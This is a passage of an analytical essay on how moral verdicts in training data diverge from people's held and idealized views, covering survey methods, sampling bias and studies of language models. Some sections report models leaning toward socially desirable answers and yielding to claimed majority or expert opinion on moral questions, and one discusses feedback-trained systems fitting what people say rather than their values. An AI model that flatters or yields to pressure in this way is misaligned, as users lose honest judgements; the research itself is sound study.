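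The second reply is enough for many purposes. Suppose 65% of people would endorse a practice under one acceptable procedure, 85% under another, and somewhere in between under the rest. A network's estimate of 33% is then at least 32 points too low, whichever procedure one prefers. But if the procedures give shares from 30% to 85%, no one can say whether the estimate is wrong, and better data would not help.

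A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests replacing the single leap to an ideal with "baby steps", each of which the person approves of before taking it. You might agree that you would judge better with more sleep and fewer urgent worries. The rested version of you could then decide what to improve next, and would probably decide better than you can now. This answers the worry that a changed person would too easily approve of their own change, because approval has to come before each step. An altruist who would refuse to read the egoist novel today won't be changed by it unless some later version of them wants to read it. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable form of idealization to consider and defer to.

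Researchers can also measure small steps. Most voters would presumably agree that they would vote better if they knew more about politics, so the 10.6 points in the referendum study can serve as an estimate of the effect of one early step, even if no one knows where the last step would lead. The commenter admits that the method soon becomes less helpful. Once a person has fixed the most obvious problems, it is hard to decide which further changes are improvements, and two people who start out alike could decide differently. Even the early steps involve judgements of value, since a person has conflicting desires and a change that looks harmless may strengthen some of them and weaken others. In a group, the first steps can shift power between members, and those who gain power will have more say over the next step.

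## Misreport and insincerity in what people write

The estimates of the idealization gap start from what people told researchers, and people don't always say what they think. The resulting report gap is probably larger in internet text than in survey answers, because most people who post have an audience and many sign their names.

### Why people express verdicts they do not hold

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Moral verdicts are especially prone to it because people judge one another by them. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, showed 210 Chinese students another student's answers to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. On a seven-point scale, participants rated a student who refused to sacrifice anyone 4.91 for warmth and 4.07 for competence, and a student who accepted the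 sacrifices 3.79 and 4.65. In a later experiment, students prepared for a job interview and then judged several dilemmas themselves. They accepted fewer sacrifices if the job called for warmth and more if it called for competence.

These students were trying both to make an impression and to win a job. People sometimes give strategic answers without thinking about their image. For example, a homeowner who thinks a new housing project is fair may call it unjust to keep it from blocking their view.

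Conformity means moving toward the answer a group gives, and psychologists distinguish two kinds. In normative conformity, people want the group's approval and may still disagree in private. In informational conformity, they treat the group's answer as evidence and change their minds. Only normative conformity adds to the report gap. Informational conformity changes the held verdict, which may move it closer to the idealized one or further away.

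Fear, like a wish for approval, can lead people to misreport their moral judgements. Someone whose government jails its critics may praise a law they think unjust. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure, whether from the police or from neighbours.

Irony and fiction are different because the author isn't trying to mislead anyone. In 1729 Jonathan Swift attacked indifference to the poor with an essay recommending that poor Irish parents sell their children as food. A novelist may write a villain's speech in praise of cruelty. The words differ from the author's verdict, but a competent reader can tell. These cases cause errors only when a developer or a network treats the words as sincere.

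Text that a machine writes in a person's name may not express anyone's verdict. An employee might ask a language model for a statement about the company's ethics and post it without reading it. If the model is biased toward respectable answers, the statement adds that bias to the record of what people supposedly think.

Silence belongs to the sampling gap rather than to misreport, because it affects whose verdicts enter the data. A person who writes nothing has expressed no verdict that could differ from the one they hold.

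### Verdicts in front of an audience

Group pressure can change moral verdicts a great deal. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 people, mostly women from a Polish university, judged privately at home whether each of 20 strangers was mainly good or mainly bad. Each stranger had done something mildly wrong, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema. Two weeks later, participants judged the same strangers aloud in a laboratory, after hearing three actors give the opposite of their earlier answer each time. They reversed their verdicts 43% of the time. In a second study, with 138 people in virtual reality, participants did so 28% of the time, and it made no difference whether they believed that humans or an AI controlled the other figures.

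The report gap accounts for only part of the 43%. Some participants may have found the group persuasive, and others would have changed their answers anyway. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of ratings switched sides within about a week with no group present. Bocian and colleagues deliberately chose mild offences, and people may give up a verdict more easily in close cases. An earlier study that Bocian and colleagues cite found that people conform less about moral norms than about social conventions or decency.

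Another study they cite found that people gave in to a majority that judged by moral rules, but not to one that judged by consequences. If this is generally true, group pressure shifts verdicts toward moral rules, and collecting more verdicts will not average out the shift.

The economist Luca Braghieri (2024) studied a milder kind of pressure in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, which compared the attitudes that American college students reported in private and in public. He promised one group anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers. Both groups rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive subjects, many of them moral as well as political, such as reparations for slavery. In Braghieri (2021), an earlier version with data from one campus, the public answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations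 closer to the view that students considered more acceptable there. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, and the difference between their opinions and those of liberals was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

A shift like this does not always destroy information. If every student added two points to their private rating, a reader who knew this could subtract two and recover the original. But if only some students added two points, a public 8 could reflect a private rating of either 8 or 6. Braghieri shows with a formal model that information is lost when people differ enough in how much they care about their image.

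He then estimated the loss by checking how much the answers revealed about the students' backgrounds and behaviour. Public statements in the published study were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university. That is the loss for a reader who understands the distortion perfectly, and most readers don't. When Braghieri asked other students to forecast his results, they predicted the average shift fairly well, but most didn't see that it depended mainly on political ideology.

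### Recovering held verdicts without exposing anyone

Survey researchers can estimate how many people hold a view without learning whether any particular person holds it. The classic method is randomized response. In the strike example from the first section, a researcher wants to know π, the share of employees who privately approve of the strike. Each employee spins a pointer that the researcher can't see. With probability p it lands on the statement "I approve of the strike", and with probability 1 − p on "I do not approve of the strike". The employee says only "yes" or "no" to whichever statement came up.

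An employee who approves says "yes" when the pointer lands on the first statement, and one who disapproves says "yes" when it lands on the second. The total share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p)

Subtracting 1 − p from both sides and dividing by 2p − 1 gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 46% of the employees say "yes", then π = (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.40, so the estimate of A, the share who endorse the strike in their own minds, is 40%. If only 15% said they approved when the manager asked them directly, R would be 15% and the report gap would be −25 points.

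The manager learns little from any single answer. Out of every 100 employees, 46 say "yes", of whom 28 approve and 18 don't, so a "yes" raises the chance that an employee approves from 40% to only 61%. A p closer to 0.5 would protect employees better, but the estimate would be less precise. At exactly 0.5, the answers carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Even at 0.7, the researcher needs about six and a half times as many employees for the same precision as a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method also fails if employees don't understand it or don't trust it.

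In a list experiment, researchers show one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. They ask people only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) used a confidential method to test whether people only pretend to be willing to die for others. They asked 1,380 people in an online survey to imagine standing in the path of a driverless car that would kill either them or its five passengers. Of these, 459 said directly whether they agreed that the car should sacrifice the passengers. The other 921 saw that statement next to one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December", and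 said whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

The month of birth serves the same purpose as the pointer. The researchers did not know when anyone was born, but they knew that about 15.8% of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so the same formula applies with p = 0.158. Half of the 921 saw a statement about being born between January and October instead. If people follow the instructions, the estimates from the two halves should match, and they did, within sampling error.

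Of those who answered directly, 41.0% wanted the car to save them and kill the five passengers, while the confidential estimate was 40.1%. If people had been ashamed to admit that they would save themselves, the confidential figure should have been higher. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect of shame, but not one of around five points.

The method can detect social desirability bias. Mayer and colleagues cite a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which 94.5% of people said, when asked directly, that they washed their hands often and thoroughly, but the confidential estimate was 78.1%. Perhaps few people think it shameful to want to survive, since four in ten said openly that five others should die in their place. Their answers don't establish how they would act in front of a real car.

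These results are compatible with Braghieri's. His students thought that people they knew might read their answers, while the participants who answered Mayer and colleagues directly had no such audience. The size of the report gap seems to depend on the question and the audience, so no single correction will work for every verdict.

### Text that already exists

None of these methods can recover the verdicts behind text that people have already written, because they all require the researcher to set something up before anyone answers, such as a pointer with known odds or two lists given out at random. Forum posts are written without any such setup, so any distortion in them comes from the writer, and its size is unknown.

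Suppose that a share A of people approve of a practice, that a share h of them hide their approval, and that nobody fakes it. The share who express approval is then R = A(1 − h). In the running example, 25% of group A expressed endorsement and 40% held it, so h is 37.5%. A developer who has only the text sees the 25%, which is equally consistent with 25% approving and none hiding it, or with 50% approving and half of them hiding it by saying the opposite. Collecting more text doesn't settle which is right, because the developer still has one equation and two unknowns, the share who approve and the share of those who hide it.

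A developer could run a confidential survey to estimate h and use it to correct text on the same subject by similar people. This would be better than no correction. But h would differ for another subject or audience, and nobody can ask the people who wrote old text what they thought at the time.

### What a network learns from insincere text

A network may learn about held verdicts even from authors who hide them. The employee who condemns the strike on the company's website might also defend it elsewhere under a pseudonym. A network will predict both kinds of post better if it represents what such employees think and why they hide it. But when the context is the company website, its best prediction is still a condemnation, so it outputs the expressed verdict even if it represents the held one internally.

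A developer could ask such a network what the employee would write under a pseudonym. The answer might be closer to the verdict the employee actually holds, but it would still be a prediction of what they would write. Pseudonymous writers also have audiences, and may exaggerate their outrage to please them.

Research on censorship offers evidence that a network's answers depend on whose writing the prompt resembles. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues from six studies that governments already influence language models by controlling the media that end up in training data. Waight and colleagues found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but they also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, and found more positive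 answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese. Some of the text behind this difference probably comes from people who don't believe what they write (the report gap), and some from sincere supporters whose critics have fallen silent (the sampling gap). The models' answers don't show how much each contributes.

The difference between held and expressed verdicts also underlies an objection to Wentworth's proposal, in which a system trained on human feedback comes to rely on a representation of human values that a network already has. A network good enough to represent human values would also represent what people say about values, probably with a separate representation for each group that talks about them differently. Because feedback consists of what people say, one of these representations is likely to fit it better than the representation of human values does.

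The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one fits the feedback better than the values do. Suppose there are ten, each with a one-in-five chance of fitting better. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In reality the rivals would resemble one another, which lowers the figure, but the values would still have to fit better than all of them. Wentworth largely accepts this objection, and it is the main reason he gives the second stage of his proposal such low odds.

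One suggested remedy is to find the representations of what people would say and switch them off before training on feedback. These might be easier to find than representations of people's values, because developers can check them against what people actually say but have no similar record of people's values. The person who suggested this doubted that it would work, though, and a developer who missed even one of these representations could still have the original problem.

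### Social desirability in language models

Language models can also favour respectable answers more than the people they imitate do. Researchers have tested this mostly with surveys on politics, personality and health, and on models that are no longer among the strongest, so the results are only a rough guide to how current models make moral judgements.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer questions from a 2020 survey of American voters. Each model played 5,441 invented respondents, with traits such as age, race and party drawn from the real sample. On nine of the ten questions, one answer, such as more government help with health insurance, was more socially desirable than the others. Chapala and colleagues measured how much further the models leaned toward that answer than people did, on a scale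 from −1 to 1. The average was 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini. The average for Llama-3.1-70B is low partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On all nine questions the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one, so some of the lean may be political.

This study compares the models with what people told a survey, not what they privately thought. If the respondents also overstated the desirable answer, the models were even further from people's private judgements than these figures suggest, because the models' lean would add to the respondents' overstatement.

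This extra lean may come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid giving offence, which developers add after it has learned to predict text. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, looked for signs of this in eleven models. In one of their four surveys, about 500 Germans and the models played landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite various applicants to view a property. The applicants' descriptions varied several traits at once, which makes a survey's purpose less obvious to people and so reduces social desirability bias.

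People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. Llama-3.1-70B rated them 0.18 points lower before the extra training and 0.05 points higher after it. This fits the explanation, though one Mistral model rated trans women 0.17 points higher even before the extra training. On a separate question-answering test, all eleven models still favoured stereotyped answers overall. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that the models have learned to respond favourably to words such as "trans" without losing the underlying prejudice, but they did not train any models themselves to check this.

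O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, tested whether answers change when a model can recognize the questionnaire. Four models answered questions about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as a random member of the public. They saw the questions either one at a time or all together, with 100 trials of each. Seeing the questions together made the answers significantly more socially desirable in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.65 out of 21.

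But the average in the general population is only about 3, so the supposedly biased answers were more realistic than the others. O'Malley also notes that a longer prompt could change the answers for reasons unrelated to looking good. For instance, a model that sees one question out of context may choose an answer near the middle of the scale, although that wouldn't explain the answers about drinking.

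Changing the form of the questions can also reduce the bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one by one, all five personality traits shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all nine models. When they chose between two equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, but the answers matched the invented personalities somewhat less well.

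The models were told to look good, so this experiment shows how far they can shift, not how far they shift without that instruction. The remedy may also be hard to apply to moral verdicts. Two personality traits can be equally attractive, but when the question is whether a practice is wrong, one answer is often clearly more respectable.

Changing the instructions is easier than rewriting the questions, but it has had mixed results. Chapala and colleagues found that asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of "what do you think", brought two of the three models about a fifth closer to the human answers on their measure of desirability, but had no reliable effect on the third, Llama-3.1-70B. Telling the models that there were no right answers and asking them to be sincere did not help, and it made GPT-4.1-mini about a third worse. Asking for logical and objective answers also made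 that model worse. Perhaps mentioning sincerity cues a model to answer as if someone were judging it, but Chapala and colleagues did not test this.

Models also yield to other people's opinions, much as Bocian and colleagues' participants did. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one of the two. They collected 972,000 responses across all conditions. On factual questions, the models corrected wrong answers more often (40.2%) than they abandoned right ones (31.8%). On moral questions, they moved toward the benchmark's answer 36.8% of the time and away from it 37.1% of the time. Telling the models to reason step by step increased both kinds of change, and telling them to ignore outside opinion reduced both by nearly the same amount.

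Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions. But the models' first answers to those questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark, there is little reason to expect its revisions to be related to it. A descriptive value model can also be right to yield, since a true report of what most people think is good evidence about the verdicts it has to predict. The models were given such reports whether or not they were true, and they differed widely in how readily they yielded. Under the strongest pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68%.

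## Whose judgements reach the training data

Even if people wrote exactly what they thought, training data would contain the verdicts of only some people, who may judge differently from the rest (the sampling gap, S − R). To leave a verdict in a web corpus, a person has to be online, write about right and wrong, and use a language that developers collect. The text then has to pass a quality filter. The model also receives verdicts from a much smaller group, whom developers hire to label cases or rate outputs.

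### The filters

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that about 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, roughly three quarters of the world's population. Most people who are offline live in low- and middle-income countries.

Many internet users write little in public. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults. People's weight in a corpus depends on how much they write, so someone who posts about abortion every day counts for as much as hundreds of people who mention it once a year.

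Language narrows the group further. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, but only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mostly on English text can push a model toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, perhaps even when people use it in other languages.

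Developers then discard much of what they collect, because a lot of it is spam or gibberish. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI favoured web pages that resembled books, Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users had linked to. Researchers later ran a copy of this filter on American high-school newspapers. It gave higher ratings to papers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Newer filters may behave differently, but any filter that favours polished prose will favour people whose schooling taught them to write it.

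Far fewer people label data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most of Delphi's labels came from educated, white Americans. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when most raters come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, the reward model learns to favour those societies' assumptions. Leading developers have published few comparable details about their current raters.

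Children under five (about one person in twelve) and future people cannot pass any of these filters. Neither group has current verdicts on most moral questions for a developer to collect. But both could have idealized verdicts, and whether those count depends on whose endorsement makes something good.

Several small selection effects can combine into a large one. Suppose supporters of a practice are 1.4 times as likely as opponents to be online, 1.4 times as likely to write about the practice if they are online, and 1.5 times as likely to have what they write survive filtering. Supporters are then about three times as likely as opponents to appear in the data (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.94).

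### Why a larger corpus can be just as wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that such filters cause. Score each person's expressed verdict as 1 if they endorse the practice and 0 if they don't, and count each person once. Let f be the fraction of the population that appears in the data, and ρ the correlation between appearing and endorsing. Let σ be the standard deviation of the verdicts, which measures how much people disagree. It is 0.5 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Then

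S − R = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This formula follows from the covariance between appearing in the data and endorsing. Dividing that covariance by f gives the difference between the average verdict in the data and the average in the population. The covariance also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, which are σ for the verdicts and √(f(1 − f)) for appearing, so dividing it by f gives ρσ√((1 − f)/f).

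Suppose the data include two million people from a population of 200 million, or 1%, people are evenly split, and the correlation is 0.05. The error is then 0.05 × √99 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of four people.

A correlation of 0.05 is a considerable bias in this case. It produces an error of 25 points, which means that supporters make up 75% of the data but only 50% of the population, so they are three times as likely as opponents to appear in the data. The three mild filters above would be enough to cause this. With these values of f and σ, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, and it reaches that level only if everyone in the data is a supporter.

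If supporters remain three times as likely to appear, they will still make up three quarters of the data after the developers have doubled the corpus. The square root in the formula shrinks as f grows, but the correlation rises and cancels the benefit. Size guarantees accuracy only when the data cover nearly everyone. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than a random sample of 400.

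The sampling gap of −13.75 points in the running example is as large as the typical error of a random sample of 13 people. Even if the corpus contained billions of words, a developer could estimate what people say about the practice about as accurately by asking 13 people at random.

Much weaker correlations can also make estimates far less accurate. Meng estimates from a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the number of answers and doesn't account for how people came to give them. Meng warns that more data can therefore make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

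This happened in two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares their estimates with official counts. One survey recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau ran the other, which had about 75,000 responses. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 14. The Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people.

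The official count revealed the error in these surveys, but there is no official count of moral verdicts. A developer who sees only the dataset cannot tell whether people who endorse an act are more likely to be included than people who don't, because the dataset contains only those who were included. To find out, the developer needs some information about the people who are missing.

### Whose views models match

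Researchers can also compare a finished model's answers with surveys of different populations. Two well-known studies from 2023 did this with models that are now obsolete. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models with American opinion polls and found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and that the models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people poorly. *Which Humans?*, by Atari and colleagues, found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less ChatGPT's answers resembled those of its people.

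More recent tests also show a Western lean, though a less consistent one. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as one about an arranged marriage, as if they came from users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 pieces of advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared these scores with how people in each country answered related questions in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values.

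On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The difference was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist (−0.43). The topics with the largest differences were arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage, at about 1.8 points each. When users asked whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

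The average of 0.76 is hard to interpret. For example, a survey question about obedience in children served as the benchmark for a dilemma about reporting a family member, and a 3 on one scale need not mean the same as a 3 on the other. Germany's difference was 0.68, nearly as large as India's, although Germany is a WEIRD society. Part of the average may therefore reflect a mismatch between the scales. Comparisons between countries are less affected by this problem, and Nigeria's difference stands out. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so a model that gave much the same advice everywhere could produce that result without any stereotype.

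The Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas allow a more direct test of moral verdicts. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) turned these dilemmas into choices about whom a robot should help first: many people or few, the young or the old, people of higher or lower status. Four models made 57,600 such choices in English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan. Ng and Kasneci then checked whether the models' preferences were stronger for countries where people's preferences are stronger. Americans, for example, have a fairly strong preference for saving more lives, while Japan's is the weakest of 117 countries.

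The models' choices barely followed the human order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, they scored 0.086 overall, though one model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. Ng and Kasneci also report that the models did better in Western languages. They count a model's choices for a country as well calibrated if they fit the human order and favour the same side as people there do. This was true in 31% of cases in English and 32% in Spanish, but only 19% in Chinese and 17% in Japanese.

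That contrast depends on the second requirement. If fitting the human order is enough, the shares are 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese. The second requirement is also more doubtful, because people who would spare a young person's life before an old person's might not want a robot to comfort the young person first. Ng and Kasneci also note that many of the successes in English and Spanish came from a rigid rule, such as always helping the larger group, that happened to fit the order. The models have all since been superseded, and the study is stronger evidence that they ignored differences between countries than that they had learned Western views in particular.

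Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 older models on Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages. Most matched human preferences poorly, but most did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match and 2.45 the worst possible, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. If the share of training text in a language determined how well a model represented its speakers, English should have had the best score.

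One possible explanation is that the human benchmark also has a sampling gap. The Moral Machine collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people, but they were volunteers who found a website. Volunteers in a poor country may resemble internet users elsewhere more than their neighbours. A model trained on internet text could then match the volunteers and still misrepresent the country. The World Values Survey is a better benchmark in this respect because most of its interviewers visit people in person.

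None of these newer tests isolates the sampling gap. They compare a model's output with what a population expresses, so the difference also includes the effects of pooling, prediction error and any further training. For example, a company might train its model to respect personal autonomy, and the model would then give individualist advice even if its training text represented everyone equally. The tests also treat each country or language as a unit, so a model could match a country's average and still be far from the views of its poorest people.

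### Reweighting, recruiting and prompting

Pollsters usually correct a skewed sample by reweighting it, giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to people from overrepresented ones. In the running example, group A is 60% of the population and writes 85% of the text, so each of its verdicts gets a weight of 60/85, or about 0.71. Group B is 40% of the population and writes 15% of the text, so each of its verdicts gets a weight of 40/15, or about 2.67. The weighted share of endorsements is 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 80% = 47%, the same as in the population.

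Reweighting works here because the example assumes that the members of each group who write are typical of it. Suppose instead that only 60% of group B's writers express endorsement, compared with 80% of the whole group. The unweighted share is then 30.25%. Reweighting corrects for the sizes of the groups and raises the share to 39%, but this is still 8 points too low because reweighting doesn't correct for who writes within each group.

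The vaccine surveys had this problem. Weighting by race and education did not correct the American surveys, presumably because vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same race and education. The Facebook survey also ran in India, and *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares its results there with those of a smaller, more carefully designed survey. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses and was off by 37 points on average even after weighting, while the smaller survey had about 2,700 and was off by 14.

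Reweighting a web corpus is harder still, because developers often don't know who wrote a text. Groups that wrote little of the corpus also need large weights. If a group is 1% of the population but wrote 0.01% of the text, each of its verdicts must count a hundred times, so a few eccentric authors can end up representing millions of people. Reweighting can't represent a group that has written nothing.

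A developer can instead recruit the people who are missing. This is more practical for labels than for web text, since a company can hire raters in Lagos, but Nigerians who are offline have no forum posts to collect. Recruiting may not help much, though. In the American vaccine research, including people without internet access improved the estimates only slightly. An error at any stage of selection can spoil the result, so a company that invites a balanced group of raters will still get skewed labels if most of those who accept are liberal or well educated.

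The most promising form of recruitment may be a small random survey. Meng argues that when researchers combine sources, small, high-quality samples deserve far more weight than their size suggests. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all answered, the typical error would be about 1.6 points, compared with 13.75 for the corpus in the running example. A developer could use such a survey to check and correct what a model has learned about a practice. But people write about far more moral questions than any survey could cover.

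Prompting is the easiest remedy, because it leaves the data alone and asks the model for the missing group's view. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tried four ways of prompting with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question in a local language, told the model which country the user came from, told it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each method's answers were to the survey than the model's answers to the same questions in English with no country named. Those English answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 from the survey on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the method moved the answers further away.

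| | Local language | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language made almost no difference to three of the models and made Qwen3-235B worse. A language is a poor stand-in for a community's values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested six languages and found that a prompt's language changes a model's moral judgements without simply reproducing the values of that language's speakers.

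Asking for a prediction worked at least as well as any alternative for every model, but it closed only 6% to 21% of the distance. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. The gains were largest on conspicuous subjects such as religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult.

These percentages understate what the method achieves. Each model gave one answer to each question, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with the full distribution of survey answers. If 62% of a country's respondents say yes and 38% say no, even the better answer is 0.38 away from that distribution. Part of the remaining distance therefore comes from giving one answer for a divided population, and no prompt can remove that part.

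Ng and Kasneci had less success with most of their prompts. Naming the country did not reliably improve the match with human preferences, and prompting the models to reason step by step sometimes made it worse. The match improved consistently only when the prompt described what people in the country tend to prefer. A developer has to know a group's preferences already to write that prompt, so it doesn't help find out what an unfamiliar group thinks.

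Prompting also depends on the data it is supposed to correct. In the running example, a developer could ask a model to predict each group's verdicts and then weight the predictions by group size. Accurate predictions of 25% and 80% would give the correct 47%. But the less a group writes, the more the model must rely on what outsiders write about it. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which models justified their answers with stereotypes when asked for another country's view. The method is therefore likely to work worst for groups that write little, although they need it most.

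### When idealization brings groups together

So far the sampling gap has concerned what people express. For someone who wants to know what is good, the same skew may matter less. Imagine that developers could somehow idealize the people in their corpus, so that each gave the verdict they would reach under ideal conditions. The developers would still have too many people from group A. If the writers in each group are typical of it, the error from this skew is

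(0.85 − 0.60) × (share endorsing in group A − share endorsing in group B)

Idealization does not change the first factor, how far the corpus overrepresents group A, but it can greatly change the second, how much the groups disagree.

| Verdicts | Group A | Group B | Whole population | People in the corpus | Error from skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed | 25% | 80% | 47% | 33.25% | −13.75 points |
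| Held | 40% | 80% | 56% | 46% | −10 points |
| Idealized | 70% | 90% | 78% | 73% | −5 points |
| Idealized, with full convergence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

An estimate based on the same unrepresentative group is off by 13.75 points for what the population says, but by only 5 points for what it would endorse under ideal conditions. The last row assumes convergence, the hypothesis that people who now disagree would agree under idealized conditions. Everyone in that row would endorse the practice, so it makes no difference whom the developers have left out. Meng's formula gives the same result for any population and any set of filters, because σ is zero when everyone agrees, which makes the error zero too.

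Convergence doesn't help a network trained on the text as it stands, because its data still contain 33.25% endorsement. Convergence helps only someone who can correct the idealization and report gaps for the people in the data, and who could then worry less about people who aren't in the data.

Idealization might also make groups disagree more. Some people agree only because they share a false belief or are afraid to dissent. In Braghieri's study, the views of liberal students and their classmates differed more in private than in public. If 30% of group A and 95% of group B would favour the practice under ideal conditions, the error from skew would be −16.25 points, larger than it is for the verdicts people express now.

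How much the filters harm a model of goodness therefore depends on how much people's idealized verdicts agree. Partial agreement between the two groups shrinks the sampling gap proportionally, and full convergence removes it. One person's idealized verdict would then be enough, even for young children and future people, if they would also converge on it.

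## How conflicting judgements are combined

People disagree about many moral questions, so a network that answers one has to combine conflicting verdicts into a single output. The rule for combining them produces the aggregation gap, L − S. Developers sometimes choose this rule deliberately. In other cases it follows from how they train the network or select its answers, and they may never have considered it.

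### Rules that come with the training method

In the running example, 33.25% of the verdicts in the corpus endorse the practice. A developer who keeps only the majority label records the practice as "not good". This discards the size of the majority, since the label would be the same whether 1% or 49% of the verdicts endorsed the practice. Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting, but only where voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

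A developer who averages the verdicts gets 33.25%, which leaves no aggregation gap. On a longer scale, averages can mislead. If half the raters give an act 1 out of 7 and half give it 7, the average is 4, a rating that nobody gave. Averaging also gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale.

The wording of a pretrained language model's prompt affects how much each author's verdicts count, and the developers don't pool the verdicts themselves. If nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing, the model should give "good" a probability of about a third, the share in the corpus. If the prompt resembles group B's writing, the probability should rise toward 80%.

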